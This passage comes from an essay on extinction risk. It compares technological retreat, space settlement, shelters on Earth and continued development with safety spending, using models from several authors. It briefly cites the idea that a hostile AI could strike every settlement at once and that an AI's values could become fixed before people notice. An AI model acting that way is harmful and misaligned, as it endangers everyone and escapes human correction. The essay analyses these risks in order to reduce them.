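Schell argued that knowledge of the physics would survive the destruction of weapons and factories. Bostrom shows how hard it would be to suppress that knowledge by imagining that Szilard had discovered, in the 1930s, a way to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. If the government banned research in nuclear physics, the students it forced out would wonder why, and some would work out the answer. Others who knew the method would leak it, spies would carry it abroad, and scientists in other countries would discover it independently. Even if the bombs reduced society to ruins, the survivors would remember the method. If they forgot it, their descendants would rediscover it once they resumed nuclear physics.

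Real nuclear weapons are much harder to make, and a farming society could know how they work without being able to build one, but it would have to stay a farming society. Suppose a retreat lasts 1,000 years, after which people rebuild industry and face a one-in-six risk of extinction over one century before retreating again. They would have about an even chance of surviving four such rounds, so humanity would have a half-life of a little over 4,000 years. The low natural risk between the dangerous centuries would barely change this figure.

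A retreat that eventually fails therefore only postpones a transition risk, unless people are better prepared when they return to the dangerous technology. They might be if they kept good records of the dangers their ancestors feared, but they might also have forgotten those dangers or come to see the ban as a superstition.

### Losing protection against nature

Human Progress, an outlet that promotes economic growth and technology, argues the opposite in an essay against "degrowth", the deliberate shrinking of economies. The essay lists natural dangers that could end civilization, including supervolcanoes, ice ages, asteroids, nearby supernovae and the sun's eventual expansion. It concludes that humanity can secure its long-run survival only by becoming much richer, advancing technology and settling other planets. It gives no probabilities, and its claim that the effects of human activity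 "pale in comparison" with natural dangers conflicts with the estimates above. Modern humans have already survived ice ages and a huge volcanic eruption 74,000 years ago.

Retreat would mean giving up some protection. With enough warning, people today might divert an asteroid with a nuclear-armed rocket. Asteroids at least 5 kilometers across, which might be large enough to end the species, hit Earth about once every six million years, a chance of about one in 60,000 per century. A society without rockets could not divert them. But our ancestors had no rockets either, so the bounds on natural risk already include this danger. Retreat would leave us with the same risk they faced, which continued development might reduce.

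Losing vaccines would similarly cost a great many lives without adding much to the risk of extinction, since ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. Some vaccines would remain, since Edward Jenner was already using cowpox to vaccinate people against smallpox in 1796. A farming world might also be safer than the present one in some respects, because diseases would travel more slowly and nobody could mistake an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

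The essay makes a stronger case about the very distant future. In the billion years or so before the sun makes Earth too hot for life, asteroids at least 5 kilometers across should hit it more than 150 times. A society that can never deflect them faces a roughly constant risk from impacts. A successful retreat might therefore give humanity hundreds of thousands of years, but not a chance of lasting indefinitely.

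### Selective restraint

Most of these problems are much milder if only some technologies are halted, and people have already restrained some dangerous ones. The world's nuclear arsenals shrank from more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500 in 2023. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945. An international convention bans biological weapons. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research toward "mirror bacteria", artificial organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in existing life. They feared these bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

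None of these examples is a complete success. The remaining warheads could still kill billions of people, some countries may have secret biological weapons programs, and a call for a halt is not yet a ban. Nuclear weapons are also unusually easy to control because they require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. A dangerous virus or computer program might not require such scarce materials.

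Bostrom prefers to change the order in which technologies arrive. His principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that, for example, systems for detecting outbreaks arrive before new ways to cause them. He would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power doesn't justify making bombs easier to build. This approach requires much less of people than retreat does, and a single researcher or funder can begin without waiting for a treaty. But if protection against some weapon never becomes possible, it only delays the danger.

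Nielsen adds that markets supply too little safety because whoever pays for it receives only a small part of the benefit, and he suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others. He also describes a rough opposite to Bostrom's view, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", the idea that technologies that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear. If that is true, a deep retreat would sacrifice billions of lives to avoid a danger that was never very great. Nobody knows which hypothesis is closer to the truth, so there is reason to favor measures that people can reverse if they prove mistaken.

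### Retreat and collapse

A retreat to preindustrial technology would be deliberate, unlike a collapse caused by nuclear war or some other disaster, even if both left people with the same tools. People who planned a retreat could let the population fall gradually, dismantle the warheads, destroy dangerous virus samples and store seeds and books. In a collapse, the food and power supplies that keep cities habitable would fail quickly, and most of the unused weapons would remain. The survivors would have made no agreement to give up industry, and many would probably want it back. A retreat that governments forced through in a decade would have much the same effects as a collapse, and might start the war it was meant to prevent.

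Survivors of a collapse might not be able to rebuild. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that people have already used much of the coal, oil and ore that is easiest to reach, so a second industrial revolution might be harder than the first, though good records of modern technology would help. He was unsure whether people living in Stone Age conditions would be any harder to wipe out than other animals. The long survival of early humans is some evidence that they would be, but early humans did not live in the aftermath of a nuclear war.

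Depleted fuels might help a planned retreat last, because a society without cheap coal would find it harder to rebuild the dangerous technologies. But the same shortage would make it harder for later generations to return to industry if they discovered an asteroid heading for Earth.

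## Settling beyond Earth

A society with settlements on other worlds would not have to divert every asteroid to avoid extinction, because an impact that killed everyone on Earth would leave survivors elsewhere. Suppose humanity has *n* self-sufficient settlements, counting Earth, and each has a probability *p* of dying out in a given century. If the risks are independent, meaning that losing one settlement does not make losing the others more likely, the probability of losing all of them in the same century is *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 1 percent, that probability is one in 10,000 for two settlements and one in a million for three.

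But some dangers could destroy every settlement at once. If this common-cause risk is *c* per century, the total risk of extinction is about *c* + *p*ⁿ.

| Settlements, including Earth | Extinction risk per century with no common-cause risk | Extinction risk per century with a common-cause risk of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.51% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.5001% |

The third settlement makes extinction 100 times less likely if there is no common-cause risk. If that risk is 0.5 percent, the third settlement cuts the total risk of extinction by only about 2 percent, and more settlements cannot bring the total below 0.5 percent. Lowering the common-cause risk from 0.5 to 0.4 percent would reduce the total ten times as much as founding the third settlement.

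The formula also assumes that survivors quickly resettle any world that dies out. Under that assumption, three settlements that each face an independent 1 percent risk of dying out per century give humanity a life expectancy of a million centuries. Without resettlement, the settlements disappear one at a time, and humanity can expect to last only about 183 centuries, less than twice as long as on Earth alone. Settlements must therefore be able to found others, which is much harder than surviving.

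A base that needs supplies from Earth does not reduce the risk of extinction, because its people would die soon after Earth's did. The benefit of a settlement depends on how likely it is to survive once Earth is gone. A Mars settlement with only an even chance of survival would still halve the risk of extinction from disasters confined to Earth.

### Where distance helps

Settling other planets protects best against asteroids and supervolcanoes. No eruption on Earth could harm people on Mars, and a single asteroid could not hit both planets. However, humanity's long survival suggests that the risk from these disasters is small, so settlement would protect best against some of the least likely threats. A few natural events could affect several worlds. The engineer Kenneth Roy (2020), in a review of *Dark Skies*, notes that a burst of gamma rays from space could destroy the ozone layers of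 Earth and of any planet that people had made Earthlike. Heavily shielded space habitats do not depend on an ozone layer, so their inhabitants might survive and help restore Earth.

The distance between Earth and a space colony would act as a quarantine against engineered pandemics. *Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (Nick D and Rob S, 2019), an essay for a blog contest, claims that a pandemic could not spread from Earth to a colony. The trip to Mars takes about six months, so most diseases would cause symptoms on the way. But a disease that spread without symptoms for a year could arrive with the passengers, and someone who wanted to kill everybody could send it deliberately.

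A nuclear war between countries on Earth would probably spare a distant settlement, which would be out of range of existing weapons and a low-priority target. But expanding beyond Earth would create the risk of war between Earth and the settlement.

Advanced AI is the clearest common-cause risk. In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, Joseph Gottlieb (2023) cites Ord's remark that a hostile AI that struck Earth would probably strike every settlement too. Even if settlements eliminated every other danger in Ord's one-in-six estimate, the one-in-ten risk he attributes to AI would remain.

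Gottlieb accepts that settlement can remove only the part of the risk that different worlds don't share. He also considers the objection that, if the safety budget is fixed, money spent on settlement might do more good elsewhere. He replies that space inspires people, so it may attract money that would never have gone to safety. He also notes that SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket cut launch costs by a factor of about 20.

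### What self-sufficiency requires

Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, has estimated that a self-sustaining city on Mars would need a million people. Gottlieb cites research suggesting it would take at least a century to build a colony that could feed that many. A few thousand settlers could probably avoid serious inbreeding, especially with frozen embryos, so the number needed depends mainly on how much work there is to do. Settlers would have to make every replacement part for the machines that kept them alive, including pumps, seals and computer chips. Making these parts on Earth takes mines, factories and specialists in dozens of countries. Nobody knows how small an economy could make them all, so a million is little more than a guess.

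The best-known attempt at a closed ecosystem for people was Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of about three acres in Arizona. Eight people moved in for two years in September 1991. Over 16 months, oxygen fell from 20.9 percent of the air to 14.5 percent because bacteria in the rich soil consumed it. The crew had trouble climbing stairs and doing simple arithmetic, and support staff had to pump in oxygen from outside. The trees grew too weak to hold themselves up because there was no wind to strengthen them. The project's chief engineer, William Dempster, told Nick D and Rob S that also having to supply energy and all the external conditions would make the problem "orders of magnitude more challenging".

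The physicist Tom Murphy, in *EcoSphere Lessons*, points out that no closed ecosystem built by people has lasted even a century. In the sealed desktop aquariums he describes, shrimp that can live for 20 years survived for two or three on average. He concludes that a Mars colony would almost certainly die out. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because settlers could use materials from their surroundings. Mars has ice, and machines can make oxygen from its carbon dioxide, so an oxygen shortage like the one in Biosphere 2 would be easier to correct. But the settlers would then depend on those machines and on the industry needed to replace them.

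### Lunar and Mars plans in 2026

Current space programs are far from building a self-sufficient settlement. Starship, the rocket that SpaceX wants to use for settlement, first reached orbit on September 28, 2026, on its 14th test flight. According to AP's *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026), it delivered its satellites, but SpaceX ended the flight early for safety. A Starship must refuel in orbit from other ships before it can reach the Moon or Mars, and SpaceX had not done this by October. *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (2026) reports that the lack of refueling ruled out a Mars flight in 2026 and that the next good opportunity opens in late 2028.

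Musk now puts the Moon first. In February he said SpaceX could build a "self-growing city" there in less than ten years, though The Independent's *Elon Musk shifts focus to 'self-growing city' on the moon* notes his long record of missed deadlines. By July he hoped to take tens of thousands of people to a lunar base within ten years. He admitted this was a rather outrageous number, given that only about a dozen people have ever been to the Moon (Folk, 2026, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*).

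NASA aims to land astronauts on the Moon in late 2028 and build a base there by 2032 (Dinner, 2026, *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts*). The awards described in NASA JPL's *NASA Awards Moon Base Transportation, Technology, Science Projects* cover cargo landers, communications, components for a small power tower, and a nuclear-powered rover that will drill about a meter down to look for ice. These would help a crew that receives supplies from Earth. None of the awards is for growing food or making spare parts on the Moon, and without these the base could not last long after its final delivery from Earth.

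### Shelters on Earth

Shelters on Earth might provide much of the same protection sooner. Nick D and Rob S disagreed about this at first but came to agree that people should build shelters first. They judged the protection to be similar and the cost much lower. If a shelter's air supply failed, the people inside could leave.

Their figures are very rough. They put a shelter for 4,000 families at about $1 billion, which is the cost of a very large office building and leaves nothing for equipment to supply food and power. For Mars, they scale down Musk's estimate for a million people and get between $1.6 billion and $160 billion to transport 16,000. But a settlement that small might not be able to support itself. Shelters would almost certainly still be cheaper, since people and materials would not have to be sent to another planet.

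Even an Earth badly damaged by an asteroid impact or nuclear war would be more habitable than Mars. Nick D and Rob S worry that such a disaster could make Earth nearly as inhospitable as the rest of the solar system, so that a shelter would have to be as capable as a space colony. But the impact that killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago left air that animals could breathe, and some birds and mammals survived it with only the shelter they could find. On Mars, an unprotected person would die within minutes. People in a shelter on Earth might need stored food and filtered air for several years, until they could farm again, while settlers on Mars would need life support for as long as they stayed.

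A shelter is less useful against a danger that persists, such as an artificial organism that spreads through soil and water. It also works only if people are inside when the disaster comes. Nick D and Rob S suggest letting residents come and go in normal times and locking the doors when trouble starts. That would fail against a virus that spread before anyone noticed it, so some people would have to live in isolation all the time.

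They also point out that a government could easily abandon a shelter when money ran short, whereas bringing colonists home from space would cost billions of dollars. This gives a colony little advantage, because a government that couldn't afford to bring the colonists home could still stop sending them supplies.

Timing is another reason to prefer shelters. People could probably build one within a decade, but a settlement that takes a century to become self-sufficient would not protect humanity from extinction during that century. If humanity is now in a time of perils, much of the danger might be over before the settlement was ready.

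### Deudney on war and despotism

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space would make human extinction more likely. He supports satellites and other uses of space that help control nuclear weapons and protect the environment, but he would prohibit colonization. Gottlieb lists the six dangers that he thinks it would create or increase:

- Settlements would bring new opportunities for war, and more destructive weapons to fight it with.
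- The technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could direct them toward it.
- Competition in space could undo the restraints that people have placed on dangerous technologies.
- Control of space could help a government establish totalitarian rule.
- Isolated populations could diverge, through evolution and genetic engineering, into species that are alien to one another.
- Technologies developed for space could have dangers that nobody has foreseen.

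The insurance formula shows how large these dangers would have to be for Deudney to be right. Suppose Earth alone has a 1 percent risk of extinction per century. A second settlement with the same independent risk lowers the risk of losing both to 0.01 percent but adds some risk of a war that kills everyone on both worlds. If the added risk is 0.5 percent, expansion still cuts the total risk roughly in half. If it is more than 0.99 percent, expansion makes extinction more likely. More settlements could also mean more wars, since three settlements form three pairs of possible enemies and ten form 45. But a war between two of ten settlements might leave the other eight unharmed.

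Deudney's point about asteroids is stronger than it first appears, because the natural risk is already tiny. Gottlieb replies that settlements would improve defenses against natural impacts, since people could launch deflection missions from many places, and that this must be weighed against any increase in deliberate impacts. But if the chance of a natural impact that would end humanity is one in a million per century, perfect defenses can remove only that much risk, while a one-in-100,000 chance of a deliberate impact would add ten times as much. However, an asteroid big enough to end the species would be extremely hard to steer. DART, NASA's recent deflection test, targeted a pair of asteroids, the larger of which is less than a kilometer across.

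Roy, who has long worked on ways to make other planets habitable, thinks Deudney overstates his case. Countries can deliver nuclear weapons without going through space, and they will develop genetic engineering and AI whether or not anyone leaves Earth. Isolated laboratories in space might even make such research safer. This answers Deudney's argument about existing dangers, but not his argument about war between settlements. Roy admits that he has no solution to the problem of a malicious person controlling an asteroid or starship. He says that a space shuttle traveling at a tenth of the speed of light would be a "planet killer", but its energy would be around 10,000 megatons. That is about the same as the nuclear attack that Schell imagined on the United States, and thousands of times less than the energy of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

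Deudney expects despotism both on Earth and in space habitats. A country with unchallenged control of Earth's orbit could threaten every other country and effectively become a world government. A space habitat is so fragile that its leaders may have to watch everyone closely to prevent sabotage. Roy thinks independent settlements might restrain a tyranny on Earth. Gottlieb argues that we shouldn't judge liberty in space by Earth's standards, because some freedoms depend on circumstances. That may justify strict rules about airlocks, but whoever controls the air supply could still kill anyone who disobeys.

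### Torres on fear between distant societies

The philosopher Émile Torres made a related argument in 2018 about the more distant future. As people spread through space, they would diverge into many species with different bodies, cultures and religions. No government could keep the peace among them. Gottlieb cites an estimate, based on four historical empires, that a government can hold together only if messages take no more than about three months to arrive and armies no more than about six. Mars is within that range, but the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away, is far outside it. Torres concludes that civilizations would live in what Thomas Hobbes called a state of "warre", in which they fight or live in constant fear of attack. Each might strike first because it could not be sure the others wouldn't.

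Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, replies that aggression is a product of natural selection. He expects our distant descendants to be more peaceful than us, because they might live as digital minds that can copy themselves easily and have no scarce mates or territory to fight over. This reply misses much of Torres's argument, because even a peaceful society may attack if it fears that it will otherwise be destroyed.

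Ćirković also argues that interstellar war would rarely be worth fighting. Defenders would have an enormous advantage over a fleet that had traveled for decades or longer, and anyone who wanted resources could take them from billions of undefended stars. This is a good reason to doubt that civilizations would fight for plunder, but it applies less to an attacker who only wants to destroy a rival, since that attacker would not need to land or bring anything home.

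Ćirković is more convincing about scale. Torres mentions weapons that could destroy galaxies, but Ćirković calculates that tearing the Milky Way apart would take at least as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 sun-like stars would release. He also points out that messages cross the solar system in minutes or hours, so Torres's argument about isolation applies to settlements around distant stars and gives little reason to avoid Mars. And if diversity leads to war, people on Earth should worry about it too, since they live within easy reach of one another and are likely to become more diverse. Ćirković finds the obvious remedy, a powerful authority that suppresses diversity, morally repugnant.

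His last argument is that if Torres is right about war in space, staying on Earth would leave humanity defenseless against any alien civilization that did expand. This is a risk only if aliens who could reach Earth exist, and nobody knows whether they do.

Torres is mainly concerned with suffering rather than survival. Even if the galaxy were full of frightened, warring societies, they might be very unlikely to all die out. Someone who gave survival absolute priority would then have to favor expansion, even if Torres was right about everything else.

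### Whether the settlers' lives would be good

Gottlieb holds that whether we should settle space depends largely on the welfare of everyone who would live as a result. Reducing the risk of extinction is most valuable if the future is likely to contain much more good than bad. Otherwise, preventing terrible futures is more important.

He borrows a thought experiment from David Althaus to show how people might weigh happiness against suffering. In a world where 100 people suffer extremely and everyone else lives in a utopia, how many happy people would there have to be before you would choose to create it? Someone who answers 10,000 thinks it takes 100 happy lives to outweigh one of extreme suffering. She therefore has reason to want a future in space if she expects it to contain 1,000 happy lives for every life of extreme suffering, but reason to prevent it if she expects only 50.

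Under this framework, hard lives do not necessarily count against expansion. Gottlieb discusses an example in which ten billion people live on Earth about as well as today, two billion on Venus have chronic breathing problems, and half a million on Mars suffer from bone disease and radiation damage. He argues that most reasonable moral theories would still prefer this to a future with no settlements, as long as the settlers' lives were worth living. Someone who thinks it does no good to create extra people, even happy ones, would disagree.

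Gottlieb also thinks that welfare requires consciousness. Microbes on Mars would have no welfare, though scientists might want time to study them before settlers arrived. An alien animal that could feel pain would matter. The same standard could apply to our successors. If the digital minds that Ćirković imagines had no experiences, a galaxy full of them would contain no more welfare than an empty one, however long they lasted. Gottlieb tentatively favors settling space, but he isn't confident in the moral and empirical assumptions behind that answer.

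### When Earth is no longer habitable

Earth will remain habitable for only another billion years or so, and no plan confined to it can last longer, however good its shelters. In the very long run, then, the case for expansion doesn't depend on insurance, and Ćirković is right in this sense that expansion is the only long-term option. He adds that natural disasters would probably end an Earthbound humanity much earlier. He puts the annual risk from asteroids at about one in 100 million and from supervolcanoes at about twice that, which together give a life expectancy of around 33 million years.

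These figures are no reason to hurry. If people waited 10,000 years for better technology, the added risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes would be about 0.03 percent. Any urgent case for expansion has to rest on human-made dangers, and shelters and other safety measures could help against those sooner. Gottlieb also notes that the insurance argument doesn't require people to begin now.

Long-run survival would also require humanity to reach other stars. A settlement on Mars could protect against a disaster on Earth this millennium, but the sun's eventual death would threaten every settlement in the solar system. At 1 percent of the speed of light, the trip to the nearest other star would take 420 years, and the travelers would need an ecosystem and an industry that could work without outside help for the whole journey.

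If they succeeded, distance would reduce many of the risks that settlements share. Suppose people added one independent settlement every century, each with a 1 percent risk per century of dying out. Humanity's risk of extinction would be 1 percent in the first century, 0.01 percent in the second, 0.0001 percent in the third and so on, which adds up to just over 1 percent. Humanity would have almost a 99 percent chance of lasting as long as physics allowed. But if there were also a constant risk of even one in a million per century that a single cause would destroy every settlement, humanity's life expectancy could not exceed 100 million years, no matter how many stars it settled.

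## Choosing between retreat, expansion and continued development

Retreat and expansion lower the risk of extinction on different timescales. Giving up industry might be fairly safe in itself but would leave people exposed to natural disasters for as long as humanity lasted. Spreading into space might be dangerous at first and much safer afterward. The following example uses invented numbers to show what the choice depends on. Suppose retreat has a 1 percent transition risk and then an annual extinction hazard, *h*, of 1 in 100,000, while expansion has a 15 percent transition risk and then an annual hazard, *g*, of 1 in 100 million. For simplicity, assume both transitions happen immediately.

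The chance of lasting *T* years is then 0.99 × *e*^(−*hT*) with retreat and 0.85 × *e*^(−*gT*) with expansion.

| Years | Chance of survival with retreat | Chance of survival with expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 36% | 85% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004% | 84% |

The two curves cross when 0.99 × *e*^(−*hT*) equals 0.85 × *e*^(−*gT*). Dividing both sides by 0.85 × *e*^(−*hT*) gives 0.99/0.85 = *e*^((*h*−*g*)*T*), and taking logarithms gives

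*T* = ln(0.99/0.85) / (*h* − *g*) = 0.1525 / 0.00000999 ≈ 15,300 years.

Retreat gives the better chance of surviving to any date before then, and expansion gives the better chance of surviving to any later date. Changing one assumption at a time can move the crossing a long way:

| Changed assumption | Crossing point |
|---|---|
| Expansion's transition risk is 5% | 4,100 years |
| Expansion's transition risk is 30% | 34,700 years |
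| Retreat's transition risk is 10% | 5,700 years |
| Retreat's annual hazard is 1 in 870,000 | 134,000 years |
| Expansion's annual hazard is 1 in a million | 16,900 years |
| Expansion's annual hazard is 1 in 100,000 | never |

Multiplying the later hazard under expansion by a hundred hardly matters, because it is still small next to the hazard under retreat. But if a common-cause risk makes the two hazards equal, expansion never catches up. The hazard after retreat matters a great deal, and the bounds from humanity's long survival don't determine its value. The tightest of those bounds, one in 870,000, comes from the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo*, and it puts the point where expansion catches up almost nine times further away.

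The example also assumes that the retreat lasts. It could instead break down after 1,000 years, with people then rebuilding industry and expanding into space at the same 15 percent risk. They would have a 98 percent chance of surviving the first 1,000 years and an 83 percent chance of surviving both that period and the expansion, compared with 85 percent if they had expanded at the start. Retreat's chance of survival would then fall below expansion's at year 1,000 instead of year 15,300.

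### What each valuation recommends

If extinction has a utility of minus infinity, both plans have an expected value of minus infinity, and the calculation gives no answer.

Lexical priority favors one plan over the other only once the planner has chosen a time horizon, and the horizon then determines which. She must retreat to have the best chance of surviving 1,000 years, but expand to have the best chance of surviving 100,000. Planners with horizons of 15,000 and 15,500 years must choose opposite plans, even though the plans' chances of survival differ by only about 0.2 percentage points at each horizon, because neither planner may consider anything else. Without a horizon, extinction is certain under both plans, so the plans tie.

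If extinction has a large but finite disvalue, the number of future people and the quality of their lives also matter. Suppose retreat supports one billion people, expansion supports eight billion, and everyone lives for a century. The expected number of future lives is about 10¹² with retreat and 6.8 × 10¹⁵ with expansion. Expansion is better unless its lives are worth less than 1/6,900 as much as the farmers' lives, or are bad on balance. Even over the first 1,000 years, when retreat is safer, expansion gives about seven times as many expected years of life. If both worlds held the same number of equally happy people, retreat would give more expected years over any horizon up to about 31,000 years. The planning horizon, which alone determined the lexical planner's choice, therefore matters much less once population counts.

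Bounded utility makes the choice closer. On the scale *n*/(*n* + 10¹¹), where *n* is the number of future lives, expansion scores 0.85 and retreat scores 0.79 when we average over how long each world might last. If value levels off sooner, so that ten billion lives score 0.5, retreat scores 0.95 and expansion 0.85. Retreat then provides most of the available value, and expansion's much longer future can't make up for its more dangerous transition.

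A ceiling on the value of the future also gives more weight to people alive today, if we count their welfare separately. Without a ceiling, expansion's advantage in future lives is about 850,000 times the number of people alive today, so nothing that happens to them could change the decision. If the whole future is worth at most ten times as much as their remaining lives, the advantage shrinks, on the first of the two scales, to about 0.6 times the value of those remaining lives, and severe enough harm to people alive today could outweigh it.

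Both plans could harm people alive today. An immediate 15 percent transition risk means 1.2 billion expected deaths among eight billion people, compared with 80 million for retreat. But if people have 40 years left on average, retreat would take away more years of life in total once it shortened survivors' lives by more than about six years each. The sudden loss of modern medicine and fertilizer could easily do that. A gradual retreat would shift most of that loss to later generations.

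### Continuing development with more spending on safety

People could also keep developing technology and spend more on making it safe, which wouldn't require anyone to give up industry or leave Earth. Suppose the risk of extinction from human-made causes is now 0.1 percent a year and safety spending makes it fall steadily. The chance of never dying out from these causes is 93 percent if the risk halves every 50 years, 87 percent if it halves every 100 years, and 75 percent if it halves every 200 years. Leaving natural risk aside, this plan matches expansion's 85 percent if the risk halves about every 113 years.

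The hard part is explaining why the hazard would fall. After Thorstad criticized an earlier draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) developed a new model that they believe withstands his criticism. They first assume that there is no safety policy and that the hazard depends only on the level of technology. Humanity passes through each level once, so faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. If the hazard eventually falls quickly enough for survival to be possible, faster progress makes survival more likely. If the hazard falls toward zero too slowly for that, a permanent speed-up can make survival possible. If it never approaches zero, catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances.

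Stopping at any level of technology with a hazard above zero makes catastrophe certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower there, but people would then relive the nuclear standoffs and biological dangers of the past century, and with enough repetitions one of these would presumably cause extinction. This is a strong objection to stopping at the technology of the 1930s. It is weaker against a lasting return to farming, where human-made risk might be close to zero. The model leaves out natural risk, which would be the main danger to such a society.

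None of this shows that more advanced technology will be safer, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce the hazard. She gives up nothing while people are poor, and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, she spends more on safety, for the reasons Aschenbrenner gave earlier, and the hazard starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that some economists expect for pollution.

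How the hazard changes over time depends on η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If η is above 1, the hazard falls exponentially and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. If η is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in inverse proportion to time, which is too slow to prevent eventual catastrophe. If η is below 1, the hazard never approaches zero.

In their illustration, η is 1.5, technology grows by 2 percent a year, and the planner discounts the future at the same rate. The hazard is 0.1 percent today, rises for about 25 years and then declines. The chance of survival from today onward is about 65 percent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that by about 0.7 percentage points. The formula implies that the hazard eventually takes about 170 years to halve. That is slow, but the planner isn't trying to maximize the chance of survival, and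 one who discounted the future less would spend more on safety.

Acceleration can also make catastrophe more likely in their model. In one example, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule that faster technology can't speed up. The hazard is *A*/(1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology and *t* is time. If technology grows like the square root of time, the total hazard over time is finite and survival is possible. If it grows like time to the power of 1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

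The case for faster growth also depends on whether the danger comes from having technologies or from inventing them. If only new inventions are dangerous, stopping invention completely is safest. If invention continues, a faster pace may raise the total risk, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how dangerous it is to run two risky experiments at once rather than one after the other. A planner considering a halt therefore has to judge how much of the present danger would remain if invention stopped.

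A later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) restates the main conclusion that if any existing technology is risky, the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster development raises both consumption and the chance of survival.

The weakest assumption is that a sensible planner sets policy. One participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of a 2019 draft, objected that countries may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that risk won't follow the curve if a powerful AI's values become fixed before anyone recognizes that growth is raising the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result, but argue that the failure would have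 to be severe and lasting. Decades of nuclear rivalry suggest that such a failure is possible.

### How much risk prosperity could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks the narrower question of how long to keep using AI that could make people much richer but could also kill everyone. He supposes, for illustration, that using it raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. Because the percentage gain is ten times the risk, it is worth continuing until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption.

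How long people should use the AI depends on η. When η is 1, the value of life rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so people should keep using the AI until consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When η is 2, they should stop once consumption has grown by 57 percent, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 percent chance of extinction. These figures assume an annual extinction risk of 1 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent, people should never start using the AI in either case.

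A second version has a single extinction risk at the moment of adoption. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking under different assumptions about what success would bring:

| η | Consumption grows 10% a year | Consumption becomes infinite at once | Consumption grows 10% a year and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

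Utility has a ceiling whenever η is above 1. When η is 2 or 3, people are already close to that ceiling, so even infinite consumption justifies only a little more risk than fast growth does. In Weitzman's theorem, an η above 1 helps make the expected loss infinite. In Jones's model, consumption never approaches zero and death has a utility of zero, so a high η makes people cautious but the loss from extinction stays finite.

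Longer lives justify much more risk than higher consumption does, because the gain is in years of life, which extinction would also destroy. The hypothetical 15 percent transition risk of expansion would be far too high for extra consumption alone if η is 2, but acceptable if success also halved death rates.

Jones also considers people who hardly discount the future. If success brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls to zero as the discount rate does, because an endless future is at stake. This result matches Ng's extreme caution. But if success also halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because every later generation benefits from longer lives. An almost infinite future can again support either caution or recklessness, depending on whether the model assumes that success lowers death rates.

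Jones's calculations also leave out any extinction risk from doing without AI. They treat losing 10 percent of the population for certain as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of losing everyone. Parfit's comparison of the two wars gives reason to doubt this. Jones notes that safety research might reduce the risk, in which case waiting could be best. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, added the option of pausing to the model. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, he reported that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

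### Whether science should go faster

Development includes much more than AI, and slowing all of it would mean giving up large benefits. Clancy (2024) estimates in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He weighs this benefit against the danger that science will help people engineer deadlier viruses.

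If these viruses could not end civilization, they would have to raise the annual death rate by about 0.15 percentage points to outweigh the benefits of science. That would be some 12 million extra deaths a year in a world of eight billion people. To estimate the likely danger, Clancy uses a tournament in which 170 people, half of them specialists and half people with good forecasting records, debated long-run risks. The specialists' median forecast was a 10.25 percent chance that, by 2100, an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The forecasters put it at 4 percent. Clancy calculates that both groups' forecasts imply far fewer extra deaths than his threshold.

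Once extinction is possible, whether to speed up science depends on what the future is worth. The specialists' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the forecasters' do. If the specialists are right and the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare, speeding up science does more harm than good in one version of Clancy's model. If the forecasters are right, the future would have to be worth far more for that to hold. Bostrom's smallest estimate, 10¹⁶ future lives, amounts to about 125 million years of life for the present population, which could be enough under either forecast. Clancy leans toward the forecasters' estimate.

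These figures concern speeding up science in general, and a planner might do better by choosing which research to slow. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Clancy quotes, doubted in 1955 that anyone could separate useful research from harmful research for more than a few years. Clancy replies that a few years could be valuable if much more capable AI is close. AI might provide defenses against engineered viruses, but speeding up biology could bring the viruses before those defenses are ready.

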